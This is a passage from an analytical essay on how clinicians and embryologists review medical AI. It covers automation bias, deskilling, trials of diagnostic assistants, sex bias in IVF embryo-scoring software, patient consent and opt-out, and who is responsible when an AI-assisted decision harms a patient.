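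With the program's help, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth overall. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, roughly 39 of 560, an expert who had been on the right side of the 25% threshold for one such test moved to the wrong side, where the program's estimate also fell. The program probably didn't cause all of these reversals. Someone who estimates 24% one day might well say 27% two weeks later without any help, and no group repeated the task unaided. The 7% also doesn't account for the assessments that the program corrected.

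For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. The countdown did not make the harmful reversals more common, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth. The experts also moved closer to the program's figures under time pressure. Across the whole experiment, the program's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate.

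Experts who had more experience or had felt sure of their unaided answers relied less on the program, while those who felt surer of the answers they gave with its help relied on it more. Reviewers may therefore feel confident in a result they have checked partly because it matches the machine's, whether they reached it themselves or adopted it from the machine.

When a program misses a disease, nothing prompts the reviewer to look again, whereas a wrong alert at least gives them something to examine. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. The 39% is a direct measurement of *d* for missed cancers and is close to the 40% in the worked example. The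 study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

Experienced reviewers are sometimes unaffected by the machine's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). When the program marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the least experienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the program. The most experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without it. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and experience did not protect the senior radiologists in the Dratsch experiment, so it would be unwise to assume that senior staff are generally safe.

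### Errors that a person and a machine share

A reviewer can accept a wrong answer without being careless. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately hard cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could see suggestions from an AI assistant that listened to the conversation. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it.

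When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time. That looks bad until one considers the comparison group. Doctors who could not see the suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the case had misled them in the same way. The 17-point difference is the part that automation bias might explain, and it was not statistically significant. (The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.)

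If people and machines tend to fail on the same cases, a second opinion helps less than it appears to. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of tumours would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same tumours.

Some mistakes also become visible only when many cases are examined together. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had tested it independently. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that an independent test across 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse can examine a patient and dismiss a false alert, but when the model misses a case, the nurse has no alert to review.

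The fault can lie in what the designers chose to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. The program predicted spending accurately, and a doctor comparing one patient's score with that patient's record would have had little reason to object.

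### Do clinicians and AI do better together?

A program that is usually right can help clinicians overall even if its errors mislead them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared people's answers before and after they saw a program's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy if the program was right more than about 26% of the time. Students' accuracy fell further after wrong feedback, by 9.6 points, and they would need a program that was right more than about 42% of the time to benefit.

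These standards are low, and most products would meet them. But doctors can do better with a program than without it and still do worse than the program alone. Suppose doctors alone are right in 70% of cases, the program alone in 80%, and doctors using the program in 77%. A hospital that compared doctors with and without the program would report a gain of seven points, even though patients would do better with the program alone.

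Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by the physician Rajiva Gupta in the Hindustan Times, reports that clinicians with AI did seven points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Medical Economics quotes the analysis as concluding that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. The seven-point gain is a good reason to give clinicians AI, but it is little evidence about whether adding a clinician improves on the AI's own results.

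*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the same analysis and adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work over to the other. This is weak evidence against requiring embryologists to grade first, because handing over work can take many forms and the studies may have differed in other ways.

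Physicians can gain little from an AI system's advice even when the system performs well alone. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Sánchez reports median scores of 74% for physicians with ordinary resources, 76% for those who also had GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. Physicians can benefit more than this, since the chatbot trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, found gains of seven to ten points.

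Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to ignore good advice from an algorithm. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. In the model, algorithm aversion raises *f*.

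The same reviewer can have a low *d* and a high *f*, accepting wrong answers that look plausible and rejecting right ones that look odd. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians gave the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong, so *f* was 37.5% and *d* was 40%. If clinicians reviewed the software's diagnoses with the same success, they would reduce errors only if it was wrong in more than 48% of cases. Both numbers would rise if clinicians were told to trust the software less and fall if they were told to trust it more. Like the embryologists using ERICA, the clinicians lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

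Results with more recent AI are not obviously different. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that clinicians with AI did not always beat the AI alone. It also found that clinical documents got better with AI, but about 26–36% still contained factual errors.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams but usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

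### A trial with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few large exceptions. It followed more than 9,000 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network that employs some of the researchers. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask.

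The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the consultation. It raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful, and the officer could follow the advice, change it or ignore it. Here the software reviewed the person's work, which reverses the usual arrangement.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in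 the other.

The trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure or rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect at anywhere from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

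Gupta writes that the AI "improved diagnoses". The evidence is that experts who read the notes of 2,000 consultations were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used the tool. This is encouraging, but the tool commented on the notes as the officer wrote them, so the notes could have improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in whether officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

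The red alerts may explain part of the disappointing result. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged the advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these involved disregarding some or all of the advice, since officers fully followed it in only 195.

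This is the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias. The officers may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. They were also busy, with a typical consultation lasting 11 minutes. But a clinic using alerts to prevent errors cannot assume that a correct alert will change what happens to the patient.

### MIRA and the doctors it beat

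Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes MIRA, an AI agent from Jakob Kather's team in Dresden that questions a simulated patient, requests examination results, orders blood tests and scans, and chooses treatments. The team published its evaluation in Nature in June 2026. Gupta reports that MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

The cases came from real emergency department patients, but MIRA and the doctors worked through them in a simulated hospital record system. Topol says there were 500 cases and that the main comparison was with four board-certified physicians. Four is a small sample of the profession, and these physicians could not observe the patients directly, as they could have in a real emergency department. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) quotes the computational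 biologist Alfonso Valencia, who stresses that hospitals are not yet using the system.

TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) calls MIRA a "co-pilot", which suggests that a doctor is in charge. But its headline result compares MIRA with doctors, not with doctors reviewing MIRA, so it does not test that arrangement. If a doctor like those in the study replaced MIRA's diagnosis with their own every time they disagreed, accuracy would fall to the doctor's 78.1%. A doctor who caught 40% of MIRA's mistakes would improve on its 12.2% error rate only if they wrongly rejected fewer than 5.6% of its correct diagnoses. Some doctors could perhaps do this, particularly by using what they learn at the bedside, but a study would have to measure it.

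### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's *d* can also fall over time. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses people who supervise automatic systems in places such as chemical plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person keeps the hardest cases and must take over when the machine fails, usually when something unusual is happening. But skills fade without use, and the machine now does the routine work that used to provide practice. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who rarely has to act may need more skill and training than one who does the job by hand.

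She also noticed that automation can look safer than it is during the first generation, because the people supervising a new system learned the job by doing it manually and their successors won't have. TechTarget reports the same concern about medicine from David Liebovitz of Northwestern University, who warns that trainees may never learn some clinical reasoning skills and that experienced physicians may lose them.

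Bainbridge's argument applies to prescription renewals. If Doctronic's pilot reaches its last phase, its doctors will review mostly escalated cases. These are harder than the mix they see now, and the doctors will have less recent experience with ordinary renewals.

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI that marks possible growths on the screen helps doctors find them while it is on. In a trial by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

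Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI in colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured.

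Medical Economics treats this as a documented case of deskilling. Sánchez more cautiously calls it an early signal, which seems right. The study was observational and compared patients from different months, who may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. A trend already under way would look the same as an effect of AI. A more convincing study would follow similar centres without AI over the same six months.

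Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a marker on the screen and searched less actively when there wasn't one. They may not have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma, since three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for years. The distinction affects what a hospital should do, because a lost habit of attention might return after a few weeks of regular work without AI, while a lost ability to recognise growths would need retraining.

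A hospital that always has the AI running can still benefit overall even if its doctors lose some skill. The gain in the Repici trial was larger than the loss in Poland, though the two studies had different patients, so one can't simply subtract the figures. The loss matters when the system is down, when the doctor moves to a hospital without it, and when the AI misses something that the doctor would once have seen. In the worked example, if the reviewer's *d* falls from 40% to 30% and nothing else changes, the final error rate rises from 3.74% to 4.04%.

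### What about embryologists?

Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of embryologists. Some loss of skill seems likely in laboratories that stop grading by eye, and it could easily go unnoticed. A doctor who misses an adenoma may hear about it when a colleague finds it at the next examination, but an embryologist who picks the second-best embryo learns only whether the patient is pregnant, weeks later. Even good embryos fail so often that a single failure is very weak evidence of a poor choice.

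How much a loss of skill would matter depends on the task. If staff became slightly worse at grading, the harm to patients might be small while the software is working, but staff would be less able to spot its errors. With egg injection, a supervisor who takes over from a robot must immediately perform a delicate manual task on an egg the robot has already had trouble with. A laboratory manager who has not injected an egg for a year would be taking over while out of practice, like the operator Bainbridge described.

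The grading question would be cheap to study. A laboratory could ask its staff to rank the same few hundred embryo images, with known outcomes, without software before it adopts a program and every six months afterwards. Comparing the results with those from laboratories that had not adopted a program would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study. For injection, staff could continue to inject a small number of eggs by hand, which would keep them in practice and let the laboratory track their skill through fertilisation rates.

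## What should patients be told, and what should they decide?

An embryologist can check whether a program's estimate of an embryo's chances is wrong. A couple can accept the estimate and still want an embryo the program ranked lower, because they care about things the score leaves out.

Some medical choices depend almost entirely on facts. If a robot ever injects eggs more safely than an embryologist does, patients will have little to weigh up, because no patient wants a damaged egg. Other choices, such as whether to stop treatment after three failed transfers, depend on what the patient wants. A good prediction can inform those choices but can't settle them. Choosing an embryo involves both predictions and the patient's preferences.

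### When the couple would not pick the top score

Suppose a couple has two embryos, and a program gives embryo A the higher score. Genetic testing found an extra chromosome in some of the cells sampled from A and nothing unusual in B. For illustration, say that A has a 38% chance of leading to a birth and a 14% chance of ending in miscarriage, while B's chances are 34% and 6%.

For every 100 couples, transferring A first would lead to four more births and eight more miscarriages than transferring B first. That is a good trade only for people who would accept two extra miscarriages for each extra birth. A couple who have already lost several pregnancies may reasonably prefer B. They can also keep A frozen, so the only downside of choosing B first may be a delay.

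The score only ranks the embryos, so somebody at the clinic has to turn it into rough chances before the couple can make this trade. The couple also needs to know how far to trust the genetic test. The UK's fertility regulator gives chromosome testing a red rating for improving most patients' chances of having a baby, because it often leaves fewer embryos to transfer (HFEA, 2024). *Rationalization of Reproduction* (Stjepanović, 2026) describes a US patient who chose an embryo that a test had flagged as seriously abnormal and had a healthy baby. One such case doesn't show how often the tests are wrong, but the patient could make that choice only because the clinic had kept the embryo on the list.

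Patients may also have to decide whether to transfer one embryo or two. If two embryos each have an independent 40% chance, transferring both at once gives a 64% chance of at least one baby and a 16% chance of twins. Transferring them one at a time gives the same 64% over two attempts, with almost no chance of twins. Twin pregnancies are riskier, so a woman who has already had a very premature baby may insist on one embryo, while a couple who can pay for only one transfer may ask for two. A program that scores each embryo separately can't help with this decision. A doctor may still refuse a request that is too dangerous.

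Patients act on preferences like these when they can. *Best quality vs. sex selection* looked at ten years of patients in New Jersey who had at least one chromosomally normal embryo of each sex. Most chose the best-quality embryo, but 45.5% chose by sex. Many countries forbid sex selection, and a clinic can have good reasons not to offer it.

### Bias between groups of patients

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (Koplin, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways a program that assesses embryos could work against patients' wishes or interests. For example, it may be less accurate for some ethnic groups because few of their embryos were in its training data. Developers could retrain it on more varied data, but those data may not exist. They can instead adjust the program until it performs equally well for every group, but this sometimes makes it worse for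 the better-served group without helping anyone else. The paper leaves open whether that would be an improvement.

The harm depends on how the clinic uses the score. If a program scored every embryo from one group of women half a point too low, each woman's embryos would stay in the same order and the first transfer would not change. But if the clinic froze only embryos above a fixed score, these women would lose embryos that other women would keep. If the bias varied among one woman's embryos, it could also change their order.

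### How a score can favour male embryos

Koplin and colleagues also worry that a program may consider features that patients would not want it to, including sex. A team at University College London tested this with 1,334 embryos whose sex was known from genetic testing. *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos* reports that KIDScore D3, an older Vitrolife program, gave male (XY) embryos higher scores, and embryologists using the standard system gave them higher grades. CHLOE EQ, a deep-learning program from the company Fairtility, showed no such difference.

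The size of the difference matters more than its existence. In an earlier analysis of 1,411 embryos, *Assessing Sex-Based Disparities in Embryo Selection Algorithms*, Popa, He and colleagues (2023) called the differences marginal and said the sexes overlapped too much for anyone to select sex reliably this way.

| Method | Which sex scored higher | p-value in the earlier analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Embryologists' grades | Male | Below 0.00001 |
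| KIDScore D3 | Male | 0.018 |
| CHLOE EQ | No significant difference | 0.208 |

A p-value allows a rough estimate of effect size. If the 1,411 embryos were split about evenly between the sexes, the KIDScore result implies that a random male embryo would outscore a random female one about 53–54% of the time, counting ties as half. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. By the same reasoning, CHLOE EQ could have a bias of two or three percentage points that this sample was too small to detect, so it is a little early to call it unbiased.

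A model can learn to favour male embryos without being given their sex. According to VerMilyea (2023), male embryos reach the blastocyst stage earlier and have more cells in the trophectoderm, which embryologists grade. In The Persistent's *Could IVF be skewing the population male?*, Helen O'Neill of the London team suggests that female embryos may develop more slowly because they must switch off one of their two X chromosomes in each cell. These differences are visible enough for a model trained on about 500 videos to identify an embryo's sex with 61% accuracy, according to Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?*

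Suppose that 60% of male embryos and 50% of female embryos develop fast, and that fast embryos lead to pregnancy more often. A model trained only on videos and pregnancies will learn to rank fast embryos higher. When a patient has one embryo of each sex, only the male is fast in 30% of cases (0.6 × 0.5) and only the female in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). If the model breaks ties at random, it ranks the male first 55% of the time.

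Whether this is an error depends on why the female embryos are slower. If slow embryos of either sex do worse, the score is accurate and favouring male embryos is a side effect. Removing that effect would lead to fewer pregnancies, and patients could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. If female embryos are slower but just as likely to implant, the model scores them too low, and correcting it would help everyone. Developers could check by comparing pregnancy rates for male and female embryos with the same score. A higher rate for the female embryos would mean their scores were too low. Popa and colleagues could not say why KIDScore favoured male embryos, though they traced most of the gap in the embryologists' grades to the trophectoderm.

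Evidence from births is mixed. Remembryo's *Study examines association with embryo quality and male to female sex ratio* describes 3,041 births at a Chinese centre, where embryos with better trophectoderm grades were more likely to be boys. But *Is there a relationship between morphokinetic parameters and neonatal sex* found 53.5% girls among 187 births after selection with a KIDScore program, though 187 births are too few to rule out a small bias towards boys.

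The researchers who ran the iDAScore trial told Medical Xpress that the software had not altered the sex ratio. With a little over 200 births in each group, the trial could have missed a shift of several percentage points. It also compared iDAScore with grading by eye, which seems to favour male embryos too, so a similar ratio in both groups would not show that either method is neutral.

Any effect on the population's sex ratio would be small. In a country where 8.5% of babies come from IVF, raising the share of boys among them by three percentage points would raise the share among all births by about a quarter of a point. Boys are a slight majority even without selection, and *The Effect of Assisted Reproductive Technologies on Human Sex Ratios* found that 51.7% of 5,811 tested embryos were male. For an individual patient, the bias toward male embryos is slight, and refusing AI would not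 avoid it, since embryologists grading by eye show the same bias at least as clearly.

### What consent should cover

Clinics do not always tell patients that they use these programs, and some patients object to AI in particular but cannot act on that objection if nobody tells them. Koplin and colleagues consider the argument that clinics need not tell patients, because patients have already agreed to let the laboratory choose an embryo, and an embryologist who asks a colleague for a second opinion doesn't report the conversation. The comparison is reasonable, but in the Illingworth trial the software changed the first choice for about a third of the women in its group, which makes it more than a background tool.

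Company websites are a poor substitute for the clinic's own explanation. Du and Zhang (2026), in *AI-assisted IVF company websites*, examined 21 of them, mostly as they stood in August 2023. All described benefits, but none described the risks of using AI. Only seven gave the number of cases behind the program, and only five mentioned how varied the data were. Nineteen stated that a clinician must supervise or make the final decision. Patients learn little from that assurance, because even the default clinic described earlier could give it.

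*Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, a 2026 review, says couples should know what role AI plays, what kind of data it uses and the limits of its output. Aufieri and Mastrocola (2025), in *Balancing Technology, Ethics, and Society*, say patients should also be told about pregnancy rates and any later use of their data. Patients also need to know who can overrule the program and whether they can refuse its use.

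A clinic that used iDAScore could explain this briefly: "An embryologist will grade your embryos, and then software will score them from a video. You or the embryologist can recommend a different embryo from the one the software scores highest. In the largest trial, 46.5% of women became pregnant when the software chose and 48.2% when embryologists did. The trial could not show whether the software is as good as embryologists. We use it mainly because it saves time. You may ask us not to use it." The clinic should also say if its version is newer than the one in the trial.

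The hardest thing to explain honestly to patients is why the software is being used. ASRM says that, for now, the only advantages of AI grading are in laboratory workflow. A patient may be happy for the laboratory to save three minutes but less willing to pay extra for it.

Mrugacz and colleagues warn that patients may feel pressed to accept an AI ranking they don't fully understand. A clinic could reduce this pressure by asking patients for their views on miscarriage, twins and uncertain test results before showing them any scores. The grade-first arrangement does the same for embryologists.

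### What patients say

In small surveys, patients are much more comfortable with AI that helps an embryologist than with AI that decides. In UCD's *Patient perceptions on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in fertility treatment* (2025), 74% of 206 patients in Ireland were comfortable with AI assisting an embryologist, but 93.1% were not comfortable with AI choosing embryos alone. Over half did not know whether AI could improve outcomes. Chang cites another survey of 200 fertility patients, of whom 55% supported AI in medicine generally but only 46% trusted reproductive care that used it.

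Patients at a Buenos Aires clinic that assesses all eggs with AI were more positive. Di Biase, Montiveros and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perceptions of AI in fertility treatments*, report that 81% viewed the practice favourably. Only 165 of the 556 women they contacted replied, and women who dislike AI may have been less likely to reply or to choose that clinic. Some respondents did not know that the clinic had tested their eggs this way, although it emails every patient a report, so sending patients information evidently doesn't guarantee that they take it in.

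These surveys can't settle how much control the embryologist should keep, because "assisting an embryologist" could describe either the grade-first clinic or the default clinic, and respondents may have pictured only the first.

Webb, Whittaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten patients and ten professionals in Australia in 2023 for *Two sides of the same algorithm*. Both groups wanted clinics to disclose their use of AI, and most patients accepted AI if an embryologist made the final decision. One patient worried about how AI would judge "quirky" embryos, of a kind that an experienced embryologist might remember seeing succeed. All the patients were willing to let developers learn from their data if clinics protected their privacy.

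### Should patients be able to refuse?

Koplin and colleagues think patients should ideally be able to opt out of embryo scoring, even if their objection isn't a good one. Doctors let a competent Jehovah's Witness refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, whether or not the doctors share the belief. Refusing an embryo score is a far smaller matter, and it concerns a decision about which child a couple may have.

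A laboratory can't make every tool optional, since no clinic could run a separate incubator or use a different culture fluid for each patient who disliked the usual one. But software that helps choose which embryo to transfer, unlike equipment that keeps all the embryos alive, is easy to switch off for one patient. In the Illingworth trial, the software stayed locked for half of the women.

Refusing may also slow grading. At about three minutes per patient, a clinic where 10% of 500 annual patients refused would need less than three extra hours of staff time a year. Keeping embryologists in practice at grading by eye is a larger burden, but a clinic needs to do that anyway if it expects them to notice the program's mistakes.

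The loss of consistency is a more serious objection. Embryologists disagree with each other, so a patient who refuses the software depends more on which one is on duty. But the trials so far have not shown that this lowers her chance of having a baby. If a later program proved clearly better, refusing it would lower her chance, and the clinic should tell her by how much and still let her refuse.

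Opting out will be harder in an automated laboratory, where one machine may pick the sperm and inject it. Koplin and colleagues note that some clinics may have no embryologist available to do the assessment by hand, so a patient who objected would have to go elsewhere. They leave open whether clinics must keep a manual option. At minimum, a clinic without one should say so before the patient starts paying for treatment. Chang considers it unresolved whether patients should be able to opt out without penalty or pressure.

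### Who gets the benefit?

A right to refuse is of little use to someone who can't afford treatment. Black women activists in the United States coined the term "reproductive justice" in 1994 for the right to have children, not to have them, and to raise them in safe conditions. Scholars in this tradition argue that a choice counts only if people can exercise it. Price, law and prejudice already keep many poor people, people of colour and queer families out of fertility clinics. These scholars expect AI to make access more unequal, because big clinic chains will get it first and because it is trained on data from patients who could already afford treatment.

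They also fear that patients will lose their say in what counts as a viable embryo. Clinics sometimes transfer an embryo they consider hopeless because the patient asks them to. Some of these embryos have become healthy babies, which led embryologists to revise their ideas. If a low score ended the discussion, nobody would learn that the score was wrong.

Supporters of AI reply that automation could make IVF cheaper and bring it to places without enough embryologists. It could, but only if clinics pass on the savings, and the critics point out that software, maintenance and liability also cost money. The complaint about access seems premature for embryo scores. Koplin and colleagues note that if these tools don't improve the odds, the injustice would be selling them to hopeful patients, and those who went without would have lost nothing. The complaint about lost embryos is stronger because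 it applies even to patients who can pay.

### Does ranking treat embryos as products?

People who believe that an embryo has the full moral status of a person from conception may object to grading embryos by algorithm, however accurate the grades are. Stjepanović argues that every human life has a dignity that forbids using it as a mere means, and that algorithmic grading treats embryos as products to be checked for quality. On this view, routine grading also leads parents to expect a flawless child and devalues people with disabilities. Stjepanović draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who warned that children whose parents had designed them might not feel like the authors of their own lives.

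Koplin and colleagues reply that embryos do not have the moral status of persons, and that embryologists already judge them by their appearance. Neither point will persuade someone who thinks embryos do have that status, since they can also object to grading by eye. But the second point shows that the objection is mainly to selection, whether a person or an AI does it. Habermas's worry also applies more to selecting for traits such as intelligence than to ranking embryos by their chance of pregnancy, which is not meant to shape the child. A hidden preference for male embryos is an exception, because it would influence the child's sex.

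Koplin and colleagues also say that scoring embryos does not dehumanise patients, because the program makes no judgement about them. That seems right about the score, but the patients Webb and colleagues interviewed also worried about losing human contact and empathy. A clinic can meet that concern by having a person explain the results, even when a program ranks the embryos.

Aufieri and Mastrocola report a middle position, that clinics may transfer the most promising embryo first but must not discard others on the basis of an unproven program. Transferring one embryo first need not imply that the others are worth less, especially if the couple intends to use them all.

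A couple who reject even that could ask the clinic to choose the order at random. With the three embryos in the earlier example, a random order would take 2.10 transfers on average, compared with 1.85 for the best order, but their total chance of a birth would be the same.

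## Who is responsible when a person and a machine decide together and harm results?

A patient who loses a chance of having a child because of a bad embryo ranking may want someone to explain what went wrong, someone to blame, and compensation. She may get one of these without the others. A clinic can compensate her when nobody there behaved badly, and an embryologist can be at fault even if no court would uphold her claim.

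At the default clinic, the program recommends an embryo and the embryologist clicks to approve it. Suppose a patient there has two blastocysts. One has a 45% chance of leading to a birth and the other 30%, though nobody at the clinic knows these figures. A week earlier, a technician changed a camera setting, and the program now misreads some images, so it ranks the weaker embryo first. The clinic stopped grading by eye last year to save time. The embryologist looks at the scores and approves the recommendation. The transfer fails, and the better embryo does not survive thawing.

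### The responsibility gap

In a responsibility gap, harm occurs but nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict its behaviour and influence it.
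2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. The manufacturer decides how it behaves, and an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect.
3. A learning machine follows rules that it derived from data. The manufacturer did not write those rules and often can't read them, and the machine may go on changing while it is in use.
4. Some of its outputs are therefore ones that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could predict or influence.
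5. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
6. When one of those outputs causes harm, it is unfair to hold anybody responsible.

Matthias did not think that society would give up such machines, so he expected it to have to face the gap.

The argument seems to fit the embryologist's case. Nobody at the developer chose the rule that caused the image to be misread, and the embryologist did not know it existed. The Australian law firm Barry Nilsson raises a similar worry about embryo selection, saying that AI tools largely teach themselves, outside the control of the manufacturer or programmer.

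That description leaves out much of the developer's control. The developer decides which videos to train the program on, what counts as success, how to test the program, and when to release it. If the developer locks the program before selling it, it doesn't keep learning in the clinic.

Matthias's argument also requires too much foresight. A developer can't predict the score of one particular embryo, but it can measure how often the program ranks the wrong embryo first. Similarly, drug companies can't say which patient will have a bad reaction, but we still expect them to know roughly how many will, to warn doctors, and to withdraw the drug if the number is too high. Problems caused by changes to camera settings are also foreseeable, since Afnan and colleagues described almost exactly this failure in 2021.

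The usual reply to Matthias is that people chose the arrangement and can answer for it. The developer sold a program that didn't check its images, the clinic dropped the step that might have caught the error, and a regulator may have allowed the program onto the market. The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover such machines.

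Each person involved in a shared decision may have made a small choice that was reasonable given what they knew, and the harm may have come from the combination. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves much blame, but somebody can still have a duty to explain the failure and prevent the next one. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, similarly separates blame for a past harm from the duty to account for it and the duty to prevent more. A clinic that says "the algorithm did it" is usually trying to escape all three, but at most it has an excuse against blame.

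### When the nearest person takes the blame

In practice, people usually find somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

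One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had misunderstood the state of the reactor partly because the panel was misleading.

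The embryologist at the default clinic is in a similar position. Their name is on the record as approving the transfer, so an investigator who starts from the record will start with them. A year earlier, the manager decided in a meeting to end grading by eye, but that decision doesn't appear in the patient's file.

The AMA has made much the same complaint on behalf of doctors. In an issue brief published on 29 October 2026, it argued that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also fears that physicians will be blamed even when they can't adequately oversee a system or override it, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

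The pattern Elish describes does not mean that the person nearest to an accident is always innocent. If the images on the embryologist's screen were plainly blurred and there was time to look at them, approving the ranking was careless. How much blame is fair depends on what a competent person in the same position would have caught. Even experienced reviewers miss many of a program's errors, so the fair amount of blame will often be less than the word "approved" suggests.

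### Two conditions for meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding test with two conditions. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons. Governments had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over these weapons, but not on what that meant.

The first condition, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. "The system" means the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. If there is a good reason to do something different, the system should be able to recognize it and change course.

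The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that they are responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An insulin pump that adjusts doses while its user sleeps may satisfy both, because it responds to changes in glucose and because a doctor and patient who understood its limits chose the settings. The default clinic probably satisfies neither, even though a person there approves every transfer.

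On tracking, the changed camera setting was a good reason to distrust the ranking, but nothing in the clinic responded to it, because the software didn't check for it and the embryologist no longer looked at the images. If the patient had told the doctor she could face only one transfer, that would have been a good reason to examine the ranking more carefully, but it wouldn't have changed anything either.

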